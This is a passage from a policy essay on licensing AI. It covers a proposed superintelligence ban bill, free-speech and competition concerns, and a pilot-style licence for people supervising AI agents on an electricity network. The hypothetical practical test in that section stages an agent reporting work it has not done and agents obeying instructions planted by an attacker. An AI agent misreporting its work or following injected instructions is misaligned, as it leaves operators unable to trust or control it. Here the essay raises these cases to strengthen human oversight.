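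The bill would also require developers to pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. They would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) describes the proposal as a permit system for AI labs. The labs would have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and buildings, including data centres. The department could change its definition of "advanced" AI as the technology developed. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could face ten-year bans from the industry.

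The work bans are the bill's closest equivalent to personal licensing, but they resemble only the penalties in a licensing system. The government could ban an engineer from the industry for ten years without ever having tested her competence. A pilot whose certificate is revoked has already passed the FAA's tests, and can ordinarily apply again after a year.

The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, notes that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw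 frontier models already in use and leave developers little frontier work that they could get permits for. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it. The next Congress will have a Democratic majority, but Wilkins doubts whether the party's moderates will support the bill. Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight. In November Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, he thought it might attract some Republicans.

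### Would licences protect the largest firms?

Large companies can afford the lawyers, testers and paperwork that a licence requires, but a start-up may not. Critics of licensing have therefore been suspicious of support from companies such as OpenAI. Sharma shares the concern and argues that licensing companies or models would push talent towards the biggest firms. A personal licence belongs to the engineer, who can take it to a new company and show it to investors and customers.

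That reply works best where a start-up's main problem is proving its competence. Building a frontier model also takes a lot of money. Sharma cites estimates that training a system cost about $4 million when the article was written and could cost up to $500 million within ten years. An engineer's licence would not help much with that cost. Amodei's proposal would exempt developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, but a new rival to the leading firms would have to exceed it.

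Personal licences can also protect the people who already hold them from competition. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma concedes that some of the requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, on average, must train for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. As safeguards, Sharma proposes outside board members and enforcement of competition law by the FTC, which the Supreme Court allowed to pursue a state dental board under that law in 2015. Government control does not remove the problem entirely. The pilots' union campaigned for the law behind the 1,500-hour rule, which makes pilots scarcer.

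### Free speech

American courts are especially hostile to rules that require the government's permission to publish something. If a model's code and weights (the numbers it learns in training) count as speech, requiring a licence to release them could violate the First Amendment. Opponents of licensing can point to *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software, even by posting its source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was speech and the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide it again.

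The usual reply is that software also does things, and the government may regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it expressed. A regulator that blocked a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon would have a similar defence, but its defence would be much weaker if it refused a licence because of a chatbot's political opinions. A licence to operate an AI system that controls machinery would raise less of a free-speech problem than a licence to publish a model, because operating machinery is mostly conduct.

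## Could a pilot-style licence work for AI?

An electricity company's control room is a good test case for pilot-style licensing, because a mistake there can black out thousands of homes. In this hypothetical example, the company runs part of its network with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. The agents can open and close switches, adjust voltages and change the settings of the relays that cut the power when a line fails. An AI operator, a person who directs or supervises an AI system in use, watches the agents and can stop them.

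### A licence for the control room

Her licence could copy a pilot's almost part by part. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Part of a pilot's licence | Counterpart for the AI operator |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A written exam on the network's safety rules, the agents' permissions and the ways agents fail, such as trusting a broken sensor or obeying instructions planted by an attacker |
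| Supervised hours | 100 hours on shift beside a licensed operator, including at least one storm or major fault |
| Practical test | Two hours on a simulated network, where the examiner feeds the agents a false reading, has one agent report work it has not done, and cuts the link to the rest |
| Type rating | Permission to supervise one named model with a stated set of powers |
| Recency | A shift with the agents in the past 90 days, and a simulated takeover by hand in the past six months |
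| Suspension | Loss of the licence for approving changes without checking them, with a right of appeal |

The practical test transfers best to AI. Engineers can simulate a power network, and the examiner can stage failures that the operator might not see in years of ordinary shifts. The operator has to notice that the AI agents are wrong and run the network without them. A multiple-choice exam cannot test this. However, the examiner can only stage failures that somebody has thought of, and the 737 MAX showed that serious ones can be missed.

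Suspension should also work well, because the control software can log every change the agents propose and how long the operator takes to approve it. An operator who approves 200 changes in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each. These logs are much stronger evidence than a private pilot's logbook, which the pilot fills in herself.

Recency rules may matter even more for AI operators than for pilots. As AI agents improve, operators will take over less often and will be out of practice when they have to. Supervised hours are a weaker requirement, because uneventful hours teach operators little about handling faults. Airline trainees with the most flight hours did not find their training the easiest, so a regulator would do better to count the faults an operator has handled.

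The power industry already has similar requirements. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's grid, certifies grid operators by examination. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that nuclear reactor operators need a minimum level of education and number of supervised hours. A regulator could add an AI rating to credentials like these.

### Who is the pilot?

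One person flies a small aeroplane, decides where to go and answers for the result. In the control room, several people share that role with a machine. The developer's engineers trained the model, and a repair crew, as the user, may have asked the agents to switch off a line. The agents choose the steps, and the operator can stop them.

The operator is the closest equivalent to the pilot. Aviation regulators already expect a person to answer for what automation does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FAA's plan for AI treats it as a tool and separates human from automated responsibilities. The operator could remain in command while the agents do nearly all the switching, as a captain does while the autopilot flies.

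But if forty agents each make several changes a second, she cannot follow them, and the licence would mainly identify someone to blame. The best remedy is to limit the agents as well as license the person. A regulator could cap the number of agents one operator may supervise, much as it sets the number of pilots for an aircraft, and could specify which changes must wait for her approval. Her licence would then mean little unless the regulator had also examined the system.

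Sharma's plan would license the engineers instead. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw its appeal but doubted that it was feasible. One of his readers suggested a scheme closer to a pilot's licence, which would license people who apply AI on a client's behalf, much as doctors prescribe drugs that others make.

An engineer's licence also covers fewer decisions as AI does more of the engineering. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new production code the company merged (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). By September it was saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A law that required a licence only for writing code would miss most of that work.

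Under Sharma's plan, the engineer who gives final approval is responsible for the whole product, whether a colleague or a model wrote the code. But she may be unable to check what she signs. A civil engineer can recalculate the load on a walkway, but nobody can work out how a large model will behave by reading its weights, so the approving engineer would have to vouch for the tests instead.

### Examining a model as a pilot

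A regulator could also examine the model itself. Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on AI standards for aviation, argued for this in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* in 2020. Engineers can read ordinary aircraft software line by line, but they cannot read a neural network that way. An examiner cannot read a pilot's brain either, and instead takes the pilot on a check ride to watch how he flies.

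Roboff wanted to test neural networks in a similar way. Ground school would correspond to the training data, which would have to represent the conditions the system will meet, and the check ride to tests in a simulator. His committee hoped to have a standard ready by autumn 2022. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) reports that Europe's version, ED-324, was still in development in 2026, with a target date of December.

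The main objection is that copies of a model share its faults. Human operators differ from one another, and Lohn argues that this gives some protection against the whole fleet failing at once. If two pilots each mishandle one emergency in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will mishandle the same emergency only once in 10,000. Two copies of one model may fail in the same emergencies, so their joint failure rate could be close to one in 100. Agents at every electricity company using that model could open the wrong switch in the same storm.

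Human pilots are not fully independent of one another either. Boeing did not tell the first 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, so they all had the same gap in their knowledge. But a regulator can take a faulty AI model out of service everywhere, as regulators did with the MAX. A company can also have a second developer's model check the first one's work, though this helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

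Lohn acknowledges that copying a model also makes thorough testing possible. No examiner could watch every human pilot for thousands of hours, but she could run a thousand copies of a model at once. In three hours, they would complete 3,000 simulated hours. If none made a dangerous error, she could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one error per 1,000 hours.

By Lohn's figures, aviation standards allow roughly one failure per 1,000 hours for low-risk software and about one per billion hours for the most critical software. Demonstrating the stricter rate by the same method would require running a thousand copies for more than 300 years, unless the simulator ran faster than real time. The calculation also assumes that the simulated hours are independent and resemble real ones. Lohn considered licensing AI as an operator a promising line of research but did not expect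 it to work soon.

Even if such an examination worked, a pass would apply to every copy of the model. The test would resemble a pilot's, but its legal effect would be closer to that of a type certificate than a pilot's licence.

### What would an examiner test?

Flying has agreed standards of skill, so an examiner knows what to look for. The electricity operator's exam would also be fairly easy to write, because her company has rules for safe switching and the simulator shows whether she kept the power on.

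AI engineers are harder to examine than pilots. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether courts should judge the people who build AI models by the standards of a profession, and finds little agreement on what duties they owe the public. Before training a neural network, for example, an engineer must choose settings that control how quickly it learns. No theory predicts exactly which values will work best, so engineers rely on experience and trial and error. An examiner could not fairly fail someone for a choice that experts cannot show to be wrong. Choi also calls the testing of AI "not yet a mature science", partly because systems often do worse in real use than in tests.

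Choi's article, which is about liability rather than licensing, also gives reasons for optimism. In practice, engineers choose from a fairly narrow range of settings, and they can measure a model's errors more easily than those of ordinary software. Choi therefore expects AI experts to agree more readily than software developers have. An exam could already cover some of the basics, such as keeping test data separate from training data and recognising a model that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

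Sharma replies to Choi that the field's immaturity is a reason to license engineers, because a profession would push them to agree on standards. The history of flying gives this some support. The US government began licensing pilots in 1927, but in 1938 an authoritative summary of American accident law, which Choi cites, still classed aviation as "ultrahazardous", partly because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars.

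Examiners in 1927 could at least see whether a pilot landed safely, while an AI engineer's mistake may appear months later, in a use she never considered. In a shorter article for Lawfare, Sharma says independent engineers, not companies, would set the standards. They would need access to frontier models and to developers' test results, many of which are secret. For now, an exam could cover sound methods of building and testing AI, but passing it would be weak evidence that the engineer's next model will be safe.

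A licence might also give engineers less legal protection than Sharma expects. In Choi's view, a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to apply the malpractice standard.

### How long would a rating last?

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a type rating is worth the effort of earning it. AI models change much faster. Suppose instructors need eight weeks to learn how a new model fails and design a course on it, and the developer replaces the model after sixteen weeks. Nobody could earn the rating during the first eight weeks, half the model's service life. That share grows if courses take longer to design or models are replaced sooner.

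Real models have had even less time before a successor arrived. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks later. An eight-week design period would take two-thirds of that time. By 3 December Fable 5.2 had taken the lead. The electricity company could make the rating last longer by continuing to use an older model after its successor came out, but it might then be running a less secure model because its staff held a rating for it.

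The best reply is to rate operators on a class of system and train them only on what changes between models. The class could depend on what the agents are allowed to do. An operator would need one rating to supervise agents that recommend voltage changes and another to supervise agents that alter relay settings on their own. These permissions need not change with every new model. If a model were in service for twelve weeks and the course on its differences took two weeks to design, the course would be unavailable for only a sixth of that time. The developer could eliminate this delay by giving instructors the model two weeks before release.

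Aviation handles software tools in a similar way. Zietsman describes DO-330, the standard for approving tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software. When a tool changes, its users work out which parts of the old approval the change affects and renew only those. If only the setting in which they use the tool changes, they must show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one to rely on the existing approval.

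A conversion course can leave out an important change, as the 737 MAX course did with MCAS, a flight-control system that Boeing knew about. An AI developer may not know every way a new model behaves differently from the last. To find these differences, the regulator could rerun the failures from the practical test on each new model and base the course on any results that changed. The course would still miss changes that those tests did not reveal.

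### Could anyone enforce it?

An aircraft carries a registration number and needs somewhere to land, whereas a model's weights are a set of files. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers without the developer's knowledge.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka calculates that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months.

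The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the area that matters most to the electricity company.

A licence that covered only closed models would therefore keep a given level of ability away from unlicensed users for only months. The government could ban open weights, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

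The best reply is to license the activity, whichever model the company uses. A power network is easy to find, so the regulator could inspect its control room and logs, and could require the company to put a licensed operator in charge of any agents that can change the network's settings. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that used unlicensed staff. A similar rule would be harder to enforce inside an AI developer. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

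Licensing would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to attack an electricity company's network. Pilot licences do not stop hijackers either, so airports rely on security checks. The company would still need to defend its network against people who never apply for a licence.

Licensing across borders would be another problem. AI has no counterpart to Annex 1, so no treaty sets a minimum standard for AI operators or obliges one country to recognise another's licence. If the electricity company hired a contractor abroad to supervise its agents over the internet, the company's regulator could insist on a local licence, much as ICAO requires a licence for someone who flies a remotely piloted aircraft from the ground. But a contractor who served ten countries might need ten licences. A few countries with similar rules could agree to recognise one another's licences, as some already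 do for pilots. Without a wider agreement, engineers would be harder to license than operators, because an electricity company cannot move its network, but a developer can move its engineers to a country that doesn't require a licence.
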